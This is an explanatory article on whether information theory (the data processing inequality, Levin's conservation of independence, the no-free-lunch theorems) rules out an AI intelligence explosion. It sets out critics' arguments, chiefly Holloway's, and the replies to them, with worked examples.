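# Information-theoretic objections to an intelligence explosion: the data processing inequality, conservation of information and the no-free-lunch theorems

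## What would it take for a theorem to rule out an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, so that their abilities rise very fast. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in the 1960s. Most of the debate since then has been about whether such a process is likely, how soon it could start and how dangerous it would be. A few critics argue that mathematics rules it out. They say that processing cannot create information and that no problem-solver beats chance on every problem, so a machine cannot keep increasing its own intelligence. Their opponents accept the mathematics but dispute that this conclusion follows from it.

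### Good's argument

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

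An intelligence explosion requires more than one machine building one better machine. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes explicit the assumption that this step repeats, so that the first system creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better than the last at AI research as well as at everything else. In this loop, usually called recursive self-improvement, each gain in ability also improves the process that produces gains.

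Loops of this kind can stop improving. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster. When run on its own code, it might become 20% more efficient on the first pass and 3% on the second, with nothing left to gain after a few more. Good gave no reason why machine design should go differently. The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out the missing assumption, which Yampolskiy reports as the "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. Whether that holds looks like an empirical question about AI research. The mathematical objections are interesting because, if they worked, they would make it unnecessary to answer that question.

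### Faster or smarter?

"Ability rises very fast" leaves open what rises. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter addresses this in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) by distinguishing a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion.

If the computer running a simulated world of thinking agents doubles in speed, the agents and their surroundings speed up together. The agents notice no change, except that the real world, if they can observe it, seems to slow down. Outsiders get the same thoughts and decisions sooner. If only one agent speeds up, it has more time to reflect on each observation, and its decisions should improve. But it also receives fewer observations per hour of its own thinking, and Hutter suspects, without proving it, that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, cite a blunter version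 from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, who says that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess, however fast it thinks.

Hutter admits that it is hard to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence. Many search algorithms return better answers the longer they run, so extra speed leads to better decisions when the algorithm uses the time well. Still, the distinction matters for judging the objections. Ord points out that several recent models of recursive self-improvement include growth in the *efficiency* of AI, meaning how much research labour a fixed stock of computers can supply, but not in its intelligence. Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion. On its face, a theorem about information has little bearing on an efficiency explosion, since a program that runs twice as fast still computes the same outputs, so the critics need their theorems to limit intelligence.

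### Entropy, mutual information and Kolmogorov complexity

Three quantities do most of the work in this debate. All of them come in bits, which makes them easy to confuse.

Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is before anyone looks. If a variable X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The entropy is about 0.47 bits if the coin lands heads nine times in ten, because a guess of "heads" is usually right, and zero if the coin has two heads.

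Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Suppose a traveller comes to a fork and has no idea whether the village lies to the left or the right. That is one bit of uncertainty. A reliable signpost removes all of it, so the signpost and the village's direction share one bit of mutual information. If vandals have spun the signpost at random, they share none. If the signpost is right nine times in ten, the figure is about 0.53 bits, the original one bit minus the 0.47 that remains. Mutual information is always information *about* something. The best signpost in the country carries one bit about the village and nothing about the winner of next year's election, so any argument that uses this quantity has to name the thing in question.

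Both of these are defined for probability distributions, whereas Kolmogorov complexity is defined for a single object. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops, however long that program runs. A million-bit string that alternates 0101 throughout can be printed by a short program, which needs only a loop that writes "01" and the number of repetitions, which takes about 20 bits to write down. If the million bits come from coin tosses instead, almost certainly no program much shorter than a million bits prints them, because there are far fewer short programs than million-bit strings. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of that length can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

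The statistician Cosma Shalizi summarizes the main facts about Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), in *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015). The choice of computer changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. No algorithm can calculate K(x) for every string. For strings drawn at random from some source, the average Kolmogorov complexity equals the source's entropy up to a constant, which is why theorems about one quantity often have counterparts about the other.

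Shalizi also thinks Kolmogorov complexity is a poor measure of what people ordinarily mean by complexity, since it is highest for totally random things. The same is true of entropy, so a page of random characters scores higher on both measures than a page of Euclid.

### The form of the objections

The objections use different theorems, but the reasoning has a common shape:

1. By a theorem, a certain quantity cannot rise under a certain kind of process.
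2. Self-improvement is a process of that kind.
3. Greater intelligence requires that quantity to rise.

The argument that self-improvement cannot produce greater intelligence has three premises: a certain quantity cannot increase under a certain kind of process, self-improvement is a process of that kind, and greater intelligence requires more of that quantity. The argument is valid, and arguments of this form sometimes succeed. Energy cannot increase inside an isolated system, a perpetual motion machine would be an isolated system that does work forever, and doing work on the outside world uses up energy. A perpetual motion machine is therefore impossible, whatever its design. But an argument of this form fails if its third premise is false. Suppose a mechanic is locked in a workshop with a heap of steel and can only hammer it. Hammering cannot increase the mass of steel in the room, but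 the mechanic can still build a better engine, because a better engine does not need more steel.

The engineer Eric Holloway has argued in this way twice. Holloway (2018), in *Artificial intelligence is impossible*, relied on independence conservation, Leonid Levin's theorem that neither computation nor randomness can appreciably raise the algorithmic mutual information (the version built from Kolmogorov complexity) between an object and a fixed other object. A few months later, in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* (2019), Holloway used the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot raise its mutual information with the thing the data is about. François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, appealed in a 2017 essay to a no-free-lunch theorem, which says that all search or learning methods perform equally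 well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Matt Mahoney's version relies on Kolmogorov complexity. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), Mahoney asked a mailing list for a simulation in which agents improve themselves with no outside information and no outside test of fitness, and a reply on the same list shows that Mahoney announced one three months later. The most recent and most cautious version is in Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, which argues that a model that only learns to reproduce its own output has nothing to steer it towards improvement. They call this thesis narrower than a universal impossibility theorem.

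On the other side, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the argument from Kolmogorov complexity in *Complexity and Intelligence*, and against Chollet's essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). In *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay but nothing close to the impossibility in its title, and complained that Chollet fell far short of computer science's standard for showing that something is impossible. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of human-level AI, explains in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* why he thinks the theorem has basically nothing to do with such systems.

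None of these people doubts premise (1), but they disagree about the other two. The theorems are proven, and Zenil and colleagues say that nothing in their paper treats them as false or violated.

Premise (2) can fail because every theorem has conditions. The data processing inequality applies to a chain X → Y → Z, in which Z depends on X only through Y. A system that studies only a fixed dataset fits this chain, but one that runs a new experiment does not, because it observes X again. Zenil and colleagues distinguish a system that works without human help from one that is cut off from the world, since an autonomous scientific agent could read instruments, query databases and submit its conjectures to independent checks with almost no human involvement. A critic therefore has to show something Good never claimed, that the loop in his argument is closed and receives no data, test results or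 other signals from outside.

The everyday meanings of "information" and "complexity" make premise (3) misleadingly plausible, because both sound like things a cleverer machine should have more of. Yudkowsky grants the critics that a closed system without a source of randomness cannot gain Kolmogorov complexity, but asks why it should need to. Adding random bits to a machine would raise its Kolmogorov complexity and teach it nothing. This reply shows that more of the quantity is not *sufficient* for more intelligence. It does not refute premise (3), which says that more is necessary. Refuting that would take a system that becomes more intelligent while the quantity stays the same. But after this reply, critics need a reason, other than the everyday meaning of the word, to think that intelligence depends on the quantity in the theorem.

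### Impossible, capped or slow

Even a sound argument of this form might prove less than its author wants, because "there will be no intelligence explosion" can mean that self-improvement never gets going, that it reaches a limit, or that it continues indefinitely at an unremarkable pace.

The first claim is the boldest and the easiest to refute, since a single system that becomes more capable through its own work would refute it. To support the claim, a theorem would have to show that the relevant quantity cannot rise at all above its current level. A theorem that only sets a maximum would not show this unless the system were already at that maximum.

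An upper limit on intelligence is much more plausible. Hutter observes that in a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, nothing can behave more intelligently than a player who follows the best strategy. Chess also has a best strategy, but finding it by searching every line to the end of the game is infeasible in practice, so a chess player can keep improving without reaching it. Hutter then considers a formal measure of general intelligence that scores every agent between zero and one by its expected performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. No agent can score higher than AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer can run. Hutter writes that "at face value" this would make an intelligence explosion impossible.

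Hutter rightly does not take the upper bound on intelligence at face value. Whether there is an explosion depends partly on the scale. If a chess program's intelligence I rises steadily from zero to the maximum of one, there is no explosion on that scale, but 1/(1 − I) goes to infinity as the program reaches perfection. Hutter finds the first scale more natural, but allows that a tiny lead among near-perfect agents might decide which of them survive. It matters more how close humans are to the maximum. If they are close, machines can only be somewhat better, but if they are far below it, the climb could look like an explosion to anyone watching, despite the limit. Hutter doubts that humans are near the maximum but says he cannot rule it out.

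A ceiling is also compatible with Good's idea. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, in IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, read Good as concerned more with the start of the process, when machines go fairly quickly from human level to well beyond it, than with its end or extent. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes the models in which capability literally goes to infinity. Proponents expect something to stop the growth, but a plateau many orders of magnitude above the starting point would still leave room for an explosion, so a critic who wants to rule one out by showing there is a ceiling has to say where the ceiling is. Holloway's conclusion in Mind Matters that "unlimited self-improving AI is impossible" depends a good deal on the word "unlimited".

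Growth can be too slow to count as an explosion even if it has no ceiling, as a simple equation that Ord discusses shows. Suppose an AI system's capability A grows at a rate kAʳ, where r sets how strongly current capability feeds back into further progress. Let k = 1 and let A start at 1. If r = ½, growth never stops, but capability reaches only 36 after ten units of time. If r = 1, growth is exponential and capability reaches about 22,000 in the same time. If r = 2, capability becomes infinite after one unit of time. Only r differs between these cases, and it depends on such things as how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. The definitions of entropy, mutual information and Kolmogorov complexity don't involve time, so a theorem about them can't establish the pace of progress without an added fact about how long the computing or the experiments take.

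## Does the data processing inequality stop an AI from improving itself?

Of the theorems that critics cite, the data processing inequality comes closest to the plain idea that processing cannot create information. It concerns three things. Y is something one would like to know, X is some data that bear on it, and Z is whatever a program computes from the data, which might be a summary, a trained model or the blueprint of a better program. If Y affects Z only through X, then

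I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X).

So Z shares no more bits with Y than X does. Xie writes in the lecture slides *Data-processing, Fano*, "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference."

The condition means that someone who already knows X would learn nothing more about Y from seeing Z. Suppose a doctor writes a report on a patient from a brain scan alone. The report cannot contain more information about the illness than the scan does, though it could if the doctor also examined the patient. Processing that involves chance, such as a program that tosses coins as it runs, still meets the condition, provided the coin tosses have nothing to do with Y.

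The proof takes a few lines. Write I(Y;Z|X) for the number of bits that Z adds about Y for someone who already knows X. By the chain rule for mutual information, the bits that X and Z together give about Y are the bits from one of them plus whatever the other adds. It doesn't matter which comes first, so

I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z).

The condition makes I(Y;Z|X) zero, which leaves I(Y;X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z). Since mutual information is never negative, I(Y;Z) cannot exceed I(Y;X).

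The same equation shows that processing loses no information exactly when X adds nothing once Z is known. Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives the example of a coin with one of two possible biases. After a million tosses, the number of heads carries exactly as much information about the bias as the full sequence of results.

### A bit read through noise

Let Y be a fair coin toss, and let X be the reading of an instrument that is correct nine times in ten. X carries 0.53 bits about Y. A second device copies the reading and independently makes errors one time in ten. The copy matches the coin if both devices are right or both are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The copy therefore carries only 0.32 bits about the coin, and no processing of the copy alone can recover the lost information.

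A second reading of the coin itself, by contrast, adds information. If another instrument with the same error rate reads the coin independently, the two readings together carry 0.74 bits. They agree 82% of the time, and when they agree they are right in almost 99 cases out of 100. When they disagree, they give no information about which side is up. The total can rise above 0.53 bits because the second instrument takes new data from the coin instead of processing the first reading.

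More bits of information do not always make a guess more accurate. The best guess is right 90% of the time with either one reading or two, because when two readings disagree, the guess is no better than a coin toss. The second reading helps only someone who can decline to guess or ask for a third.

Losing bits to noise, however, never helps with any task. *Beyond Blackwell* (van Rooyen, 2026) uses a version of the inequality for decisions, in which adding noise to an experiment cannot lower the smallest average loss that a decision-maker could achieve with its results. Anyone who has the clean results can add the noise themselves and then follow any rule that uses the noisy ones, so the clean results allow every strategy that the noisy ones do. A critic can therefore apply the limit to what an AI does as well as to the bits it stores. But the theorem compares the best of all possible decision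 rules, however much computation it would take to find or run them, and van Rooyen leaves computational constraints to future work.

### Holloway's argument

Eric Holloway's 2019 article in Mind Matters combines this theorem with the claim that AI's recent gains come mostly from faster processors and more data, while its basic techniques have stayed more or less the same since the 1970s.

| Step | What supports it |
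|---|---|
| Processing a dataset cannot increase its information about Y. | The data processing inequality |
| AI is a form of processing, so it cannot add to the information in its dataset. | The inequality, if the AI has no other source of information about Y |
| Improving AI means increasing information, which takes more data. | An assumption that better AI needs more information, then the inequality |
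| Given unlimited data, the bottleneck is how fast processors can work through it. | A claim about computing |
| Processors will stop improving, because transistors can shrink only so far. | A forecast about hardware |
| AI will then stop improving or reach ever-diminishing returns, so unlimited self-improvement is impossible. | The hardware forecast, and an assumption that nothing else can make up for it |

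Once Holloway grants the AI unlimited data, the inequality no longer limits what it can learn, and the argument depends instead on the end of Moore's law, the trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years. Transistors cannot keep shrinking forever, but processing capacity can also grow if people build more chips, or if someone finds an algorithm that needs less computation for each example. Finding such algorithms is the kind of work a self-improving AI would do. Holloway expects little from them because the basic techniques have changed so little in the past, which may be a fair point about history but has nothing to do with information theory. Holloway also thought that "peak AI" might come soon, and AI has improved enormously since.

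Holloway (2023), in *Can AI Create its Own Information?*, left the hardware out of the argument and used entropy instead of mutual information. Applying a function to a random variable never raises its entropy. If D is a dataset, T the training procedure and G the trained model's text-generation procedure, then H(G(T(D))) ≤ H(T(D)) ≤ H(D). Holloway concluded that AI never creates new information and that the singularity is mathematically refuted.

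This version is weaker than the one it replaced. The entropy inequality holds only for deterministic functions, whereas language models usually choose each word by a random draw. A one-line program that prints coin tosses can produce any amount of entropy without making a machine cleverer, which is a reason to doubt that entropy is the right quantity. A program that reads a scan of several million bits and correctly answers "tumour" or "no tumour" gives the patient the information they need, even though it discards nearly all the entropy.

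### The coin nobody saw

A better objection does not depend on a forecast about chips. If someone tosses a fair coin inside a sealed box and no person or instrument observes how it lands, an AI outside the box has data that carry zero bits about the result. By the inequality, anything the AI computes also carries zero bits about the result. This includes the designs of its successors and every answer they give, so a guess from the thousandth generation still has only a 50% chance of being right.

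Much of what an AI might want to know resembles the coin. Nobody can deduce from first principles which of two untested drugs will damage the liver, or what lies under a particular hill. Partial information doesn't remove the limit either. Suppose the box holds a number between 1 and 1,024, all equally likely, and the AI's data carry four of the ten bits needed to identify it. Xie derives a standard result, Fano's inequality, which turns missing bits into errors. If Y has m possible values, any guess based on X is wrong with a probability of at least

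(H(Y) − I(Y;X) − 1) / log₂ m.

Here that is (10 − 4 − 1)/10, so every successor will be wrong at least half the time, however intelligent it is.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply the same reasoning to language models that write their own questions, answer them and train on the results. Let Pₜ be the model's parameters after round t, and let Y be the "target capability" that the model is trying to acquire. The model generates training data from Pₜ, and training on those data produces Pₜ₊₁. If neither step uses any signal about Y beyond what is already in Pₜ, then

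I(Y;Pₜ₊₁) ≤ I(Y;Pₜ).

The same argument applies to each round, so no later model has more information about Y than the one that started the process. The proof works for any method of generating data and any method of training, including those not yet invented. This is the most serious form of the objection because it is so general, describes an actual research programme, states its assumption openly and needs no claim about hardware. Wang and colleagues also say that outside data, or a check against the true answers, would break the argument because either can add information about Y.

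The result is correct for a closed loop, which receives no signals from outside. But it leaves open how much a system could improve before reaching the limit, whether a self-improving AI has to work in a closed loop, and what Y would have to be for the limit to apply to intelligence.

### How far below the ceiling?

I(Y;X) is a ceiling on what any procedure, even with unlimited computation, could learn about Y from the data X. A system can learn far less than this. Suppose a dataset contains three independent readings of the coin, each right nine times in ten. A crude program reports only the first reading, so its answers are right 90% of the time and carry 0.53 bits. It then writes a successor that takes a majority vote of the same three readings. The successor's answers are right 97% of the time and carry 0.82 bits. The ceiling is 0.86 bits for both programs. The majority vote falls slightly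 short of it because its answer does not record whether the vote was unanimous.

This improvement is possible because the successor goes back to the dataset. If it could see only the crude program's answers, it could extract at most 0.53 bits. A critic who applies the inequality to a series of AI systems therefore has to say what each one inherits. In the proof by Wang and colleagues, all the information passes through the previous model's parameters. If a developer instead keeps the original training data and trains the next model on them with a better method, the limit is the information in the data rather than the information the last model absorbed.

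A model can have room to improve even when only its parameters survive, because they may determine a good answer that the model rarely gives. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, acknowledge that self-improvement without feedback seems at first to conflict with the data processing inequality. They tested a simple form of it on seven models and six tasks. A model produced 50 answers to each question, and the procedure kept the one to which the model had assigned the highest probability. This was often more accurate than the usual method of taking the most likely next word at each step. Training some of the models on answers they had selected this way also improved their performance.

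No outside source graded the model's answers. Huang and colleagues explain the gain as the extraction of "hidden knowledge", which they call a computational phenomenon, not a statistical one. Calculating the probability of a given answer under the model can be easy even when finding the most probable answer is hard. The selection worked because the answers to which the models assigned higher probability tended to be correct. Where a model assigns high probability to wrong answers, the same procedure would reinforce its mistakes.

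Improvement of this kind can run out. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) therefore separates "recursively self-improving" systems from "unboundedly self-improving" ones. It interprets the theory as showing that a system can refine itself up to some limit without new outside resources, but that open-ended improvement requires a continuing supply of data, computing power or contact with an environment, or else a new element in the system's design. The survey lists computing power even though the data processing inequality gives it no role. More computation cannot raise the limit that the inequality sets, but it may bring a system much closer to that limit.

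The theorem does not show how close today's systems are to the limit. To use it as a practical limit, a critic would have to estimate how much the world's existing data could reveal about, say, the causes of Alzheimer's disease to a reader with unlimited time, and nobody has a method for doing that. The inequality would hold whether AI had already extracted most of that information, as a critic may suspect, or only a millionth of it. Zenil and colleagues, who are sceptical of self-improvement through language models alone, similarly argue that an objection based only on this inequality cannot be used to choose between two procedures that work on the same evidence, since both obey it.

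### Opening the box

The AI could also open the box. If it takes a new reading X′, its answers no longer depend on Y only through the old data, and the ceiling becomes

I(Y;X,X′) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;X′|X).

The second term measures what the new reading adds to the old ones. Another copy of a file the system already has adds nothing, however long the file is. Zenil and colleagues therefore warn that a large body of real-world data may do little to correct a model that already represents what is in it. But data that look worthless alone can be decisive in combination. Tulsiani gives the example of two independent coin tosses and a third bit that records whether they match. Neither toss alone carries any information about the other, but either one combined with the third bit reveals the other completely. Similarly, an encrypted message and its key reveal the original text only when combined.

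An autonomous system can collect new data without people by reading instruments and running experiments. How much outside data it needs is less clear. According to the survey, Zenil and colleagues hold that unbounded self-improvement through self-training needs an outside signal that never dwindles to nothing, unless the system also builds explicit models of how things work. Their current paper sets a weaker condition, under which the share of outside data may shrink towards zero as long as the corrections keep accumulating.

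Intelligence also affects how much information each observation provides. Xie's slides include an old puzzle about twelve coins, at most one of which is counterfeit and may be either heavier or lighter than the rest. There are 25 possibilities, or 4.64 bits if all are equally likely, and each weighing on a balance has three possible results. Weighing one coin against another first gives only 0.79 bits on average, because the scales will probably balance. Weighing four against four gives 1.58 bits, twice as much from the same balance and almost the most that any three-way result can give. A good plan solves the puzzle in three weighings.

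A critic might answer that an AI that depends on experiments is not really improving *itself*. The word can be used that way, but this rules out very little. Good's argument was about machines that design better machines, and human engineers design machines using laboratories and test benches. The theorem applies to human minds too, so they also need to observe the world. In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes the conclusion of the parallel argument from Kolmogorov complexity as the claim that an AI needs a high-bandwidth sensory feed to grow up, which, if true, would be a reason to give it one.

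The comparison with perpetual motion has the same difficulty. *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) imagines carmakers in 1925 racing to build a car that needs no fuel, and suggests that investment in a superintelligence singularity is the modern equivalent. The post looks to the physics of information for an explanation, but acknowledges that this work is far from complete. A fuelless car is impossible because it takes in no energy, but an AI that runs experiments does take in information, much as an ordinary car takes in fuel.

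Experiments take time, and an AI that depends on them may progress no faster than they do. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow an intelligence explosion but not prevent it. That claim, correct or not, is about how quickly data can arrive, which the inequality does not address.

### Information about what?

Even if the loop is closed and the system has reached its ceiling, the critic still has to say what Y is. That is obvious for the coin in the box, but much less obvious when the claim is that an AI cannot become more *intelligent*.

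The formula in the proof by Wang and colleagues is meaningful only if the "target capability" is a random variable, which could have taken different values with certain probabilities. Perfect play at chess does not fit this requirement well. The rules fix which moves are best, so if Y is the list of best moves, its entropy is zero, and so is its mutual information with anything else. A beginner's program and a flawless one both have zero bits of information about Y, and the inequality reduces to 0 ≤ 0. One could instead assign probabilities to the moves to represent human ignorance of which are best. But a dataset that includes the rules already determines the answer, so the ceiling set by the inequality is as high as it can be, and perfect play lies within it. Either way, the theorem does not prevent a beginner's program from becoming a flawless one, and the same reasoning applies to mathematical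 truths.

Another candidate comes from the Twitter user @atroyn, whose argument against recursive self-improvement is the subject of *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*. The argument defines intelligence as skill at predicting the state of the world correctly, "given available information". This supplies a Y, the state of the world, and a closed system cannot gain information about that beyond what its data contain. But the objection fails because the definition judges predictions relative to the available information. If two systems have the same data, the one that predicts better is more intelligent, so a system can become more intelligent without gaining information, until its predictions are the best that the data allow.

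Or suppose two learning programs have seen no data about a new disease, so each has zero bits of information about which patients have it. Given the same thousand medical records, one program finds the combination of symptoms that marks the disease and the other misses it. Most people would call the first program the better learner, yet both started with the same information about the disease, and the records set the same limit on how much each could learn about it. The critic can reply that the better learner must have contained information about something else, such as the kinds of pattern that diseases tend to produce. That may well be part of the explanation, and a closed loop could not add to that information beyond what its data contain. But the first program might simply have checked more combinations, or checked them in a more efficient order, and such improvements require no new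 information about diseases.

Shannon's mutual information has a weakness in this debate because it requires a probability distribution over Y, and most of the things an AI might come to know are single facts, not draws from a known source. Algorithmic mutual information, which Holloway used in 2018, avoids this problem by measuring the information that one individual string contains about another.

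## What does Levin's conservation of independence forbid?

The definition of algorithmic mutual information needs only Kolmogorov complexity. For two strings a and b,

I(a:b) = K(a) + K(b) − K(a,b),

where K(a,b) is the length of the shortest program that prints both strings. The result is the number of bits that someone saves by describing a and b together instead of separately. A thousand random bits take about 1,000 bits to describe, and so does a copy of them. One program can print the string twice, so the pair also takes only about 1,000 bits, and the two copies share about 1,000. Two thousand-bit strings from separate series of coin tosses almost certainly share next to nothing.

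### An uninformed witness

Levin's theorem dates from 1974 and has two parts, one about computation and one about chance. The part about computation says that for any computable procedure A,

I(A(a):b) ≤ I(a:b) + c,

where the constant c depends on A but not on a or b. Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (1984), put the idea more vividly: "Torturing an uninformed witness cannot give information about the crime!"

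The proof starts from the pair (a, A(a)). A program can compute the pair from a, and a from the pair, so both carry the same information about b. Dropping a from the pair leaves A(a), and removing part of an object cannot increase its information about b. This last step depends on how information is defined. Kolmogorov's original measure from 1965 was K(a) − K(a|b), where K(a|b) is the length of the shortest program that turns b into a. With that measure, the inequality is false even when A only cuts off half of a.

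The part about chance limits what a string w of random bits can add to a. Averaged over all values of w, 2 to the power I((a,w):b) is at most a constant times 2 to the power I(a:b). Gaining k bits of information about b multiplies 2 to the power I(a:b) by 2ᵏ, so such gains alone would push the average over the limit if they happened much more often than once in 2ᵏ tries. Random bits therefore supply k bits about b with probability at most about 2⁻ᵏ.

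Suppose b is a 1,000-bit encryption key made by tossing coins, and a is a burnt page with only the first 400 bits legible. A short program can reverse those 400 bits, scramble them or search them for patterns for a billion years, and its output will still share no more than about 400 bits of information with the key. If it fills in the other 600 at random, about half of its guesses will be right, but this adds no information because nothing shows which half. It could gain twenty bits of information by guessing the next twenty bits correctly, but the chance of that is about one in a million.

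The program can do much better if something reports when a guess is right. If a lock opens only for the correct twenty bits, the program can try all million or so combinations. The theorem still holds, because the lock contains twenty bits of information about the combination and counts as part of the input. In *Intelligence and Halting Oracles*, a 2018 discussion on the Peaceful Science forum, Holloway made the similar point that recognising and keeping a lucky string takes the same information as producing it reliably.

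That information does not have to come from a mind. A participant in *We Are Mystified by Eric Holloway*, another discussion on the forum, gave the example of bacteria exposed to the antibiotic streptomycin. Mutations occur at random, but cells with helpful mutations grow faster, so the population comes to carry information about its surroundings. An AI that varied drug molecules at random and tested each one in a laboratory would gain information in the same way.

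### When the program is the source

The constant in Levin's inequality is negligible for a short program but can be large for a long one. If someone writes the missing 600 bits of the key into the program's code, the program prints the whole key when given the burnt page. The key shares 600 more bits with b than the page does, which is consistent with the theorem because the constant for this program is at least about 600.

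A short derivation shows how large the constant can get. A fixed interpreter can compute A(a) from a and the text of A, so I(A(a):b) exceeds I((a,A):b) by at most a small constant. Describing a and A together takes at most K(a) + K(A) bits, and describing a, A and b together takes at least K(a,b), again up to small constants. Putting both facts into the definition gives

I(A(a):b) ≤ I(a:b) + K(A) + c′,

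where c′ no longer depends on A.

If A is a language model with a trillion bits of parameters, K(A) may be close to a trillion. The inequality then allows the model's replies to contain far more information about the world than its prompts do. For example, a ten-word question about the rivers of France can get an answer full of facts that weren't in the question. The model learned those facts from text written by people who had looked at rivers or maps.

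The theorem therefore limits the information in an AI's output to what the input and the AI contain together. This is a much weaker restriction than limiting it to the input alone when the AI has already absorbed a large part of the internet.

### A sequence that nobody can guess

Levin himself applied the theorem to mathematical logic. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no program can list axioms to add to it that would settle every statement of arithmetic without contradiction. Gödel nevertheless thought mathematicians might keep recognising new axioms as evident, in a way that a machine could not imitate, until every clearly posed yes-or-no question had an answer.

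The incompleteness theorem leaves open the possibility that mathematical insight might complete arithmetic, because some things that no program can do are easy by other means. For example, no program can print an incompressible string much longer than itself, but a person can produce one by flipping a coin. *Forbidden Information* (Levin, 2013) describes an artificial theory that no program can complete, although choosing at random between pairs of axioms completes it with a probability of 99%.

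Levin proved that rolling dice cannot produce a consistent completion of Peano arithmetic. Every such completion contains unlimited information about one particular sequence. *Mutual Information, the Independence Postulate, and Depth* (Porter, 2015) explains the result using Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a universal computer eventually stops when coin tosses supply its program.

The binary digits of Ω encode the solution to the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. Someone who knew the first thousand digits could run all programs side by side and add up the probabilities of those that had stopped. Once the total reached the value given by those digits, any program of up to a thousand bits that was still running would never stop, because stopping would push the total above Ω. The method would work in principle, but it would take an unimaginably long time.

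Alan Turing had already proved that no program can solve the halting problem. Levin's inequalities show that adding randomness hardly helps. Random bits supply k bits of information about Ω with a probability of only about 2⁻ᵏ, and no later computation improves on this. A completion of arithmetic restricted to n-bit statements contains nearly n bits of information about a sequence of this kind, which Levin compares to a password, so the probability that a randomised program produces such a completion falls roughly as 2⁻ⁿ.

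### From computation to physics

Gödel did not propose to choose axioms by tossing coins. To dispose of Gödel's hope, Levin needed a claim about every physical process, including whatever goes on in the heads of mathematicians. The Independence Postulate, which the 1984 paper had already put forward and applied to probability theory and other subjects, makes such a claim. Let X be a sequence that an n-bit mathematical statement defines, and let Y be a sequence that someone can find in the physical world by following k bits of directions. Then, for some small constant c,

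I(X:Y) < k + n + c.

The terms k and n account for information that the directions or the definition could supply. In a long enough record of coin tosses, the first thirty digits of Ω will appear somewhere by chance, but directions to the right place will usually take about thirty bits. Similarly, a mathematician could define a number whose digits spell out this morning's newspaper, but the definition would have to be about as long as the newspaper, unless the text can be compressed. Under the postulate, X and Y share almost no information when the directions and the definition are both short, however much information each contains.

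For example, Levin's postulate implies that the library of all mathematical publications has little information about the sequence of all true statements of arithmetic. Levin adds that this matters little, because that sequence has little information about the stock market.

Levin says in both papers that nobody can prove the Independence Postulate, and in the later one he compares it to the impossibility of generating power from uniform heat. The argument for it is inductive. Scientists explain complicated processes by reducing them to simpler ones, and the simpler ones have so far been deterministic or random. Neither kind can increase information about a fixed target. A process that produced unlimited information about Ω would therefore need an elementary source that nobody could explain further. Levin concedes that such sources might exist, but assumes they don't.

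Porter accepts the theorem but is less confident in the postulate. It is unclear which sequences count as physically obtainable. A program can print better and better approximations to Ω, and every digit eventually settles at its correct value, although nobody can tell when that has happened. Porter asks what principle makes the limit of this process unobtainable when the process itself could run on a real machine. Some researchers also argue that physics might permit hypercomputation, meaning computation beyond the power of any ordinary computer. The postulate rules this out, and Porter thinks that "such a strong conclusion ought not come for free".

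The postulate matters to arguments about AI because it covers brains and computers equally. Anyone who accepts it has to conclude that neither human mathematicians nor machines can obtain significant information about Ω.

### Holloway's argument that AI is impossible

In 2018, Holloway used Levin's theorem to argue that no AI program can reproduce human intelligence. Every AI program is equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so works by fixed rules, perhaps with some randomness. According to Holloway, Levin's theorem shows that no combination of rules and randomness can create mutual information, but human minds do create it. If this argument were right, it would also rule out an intelligence explosion that depends on machines reaching the human level.

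Levin's theorem is not about minds, so the argument needs separate evidence that minds can do what machines cannot. Holloway gives the example of a road sign's designer, who he says creates mutual information between the sign and the way home. But the designer has to know where the roads go, from driving them or seeing a map, or the sign would be right only by luck. The designer passes information from the landscape to the sign, and a machine with a satellite receiver and a printer could do the same.

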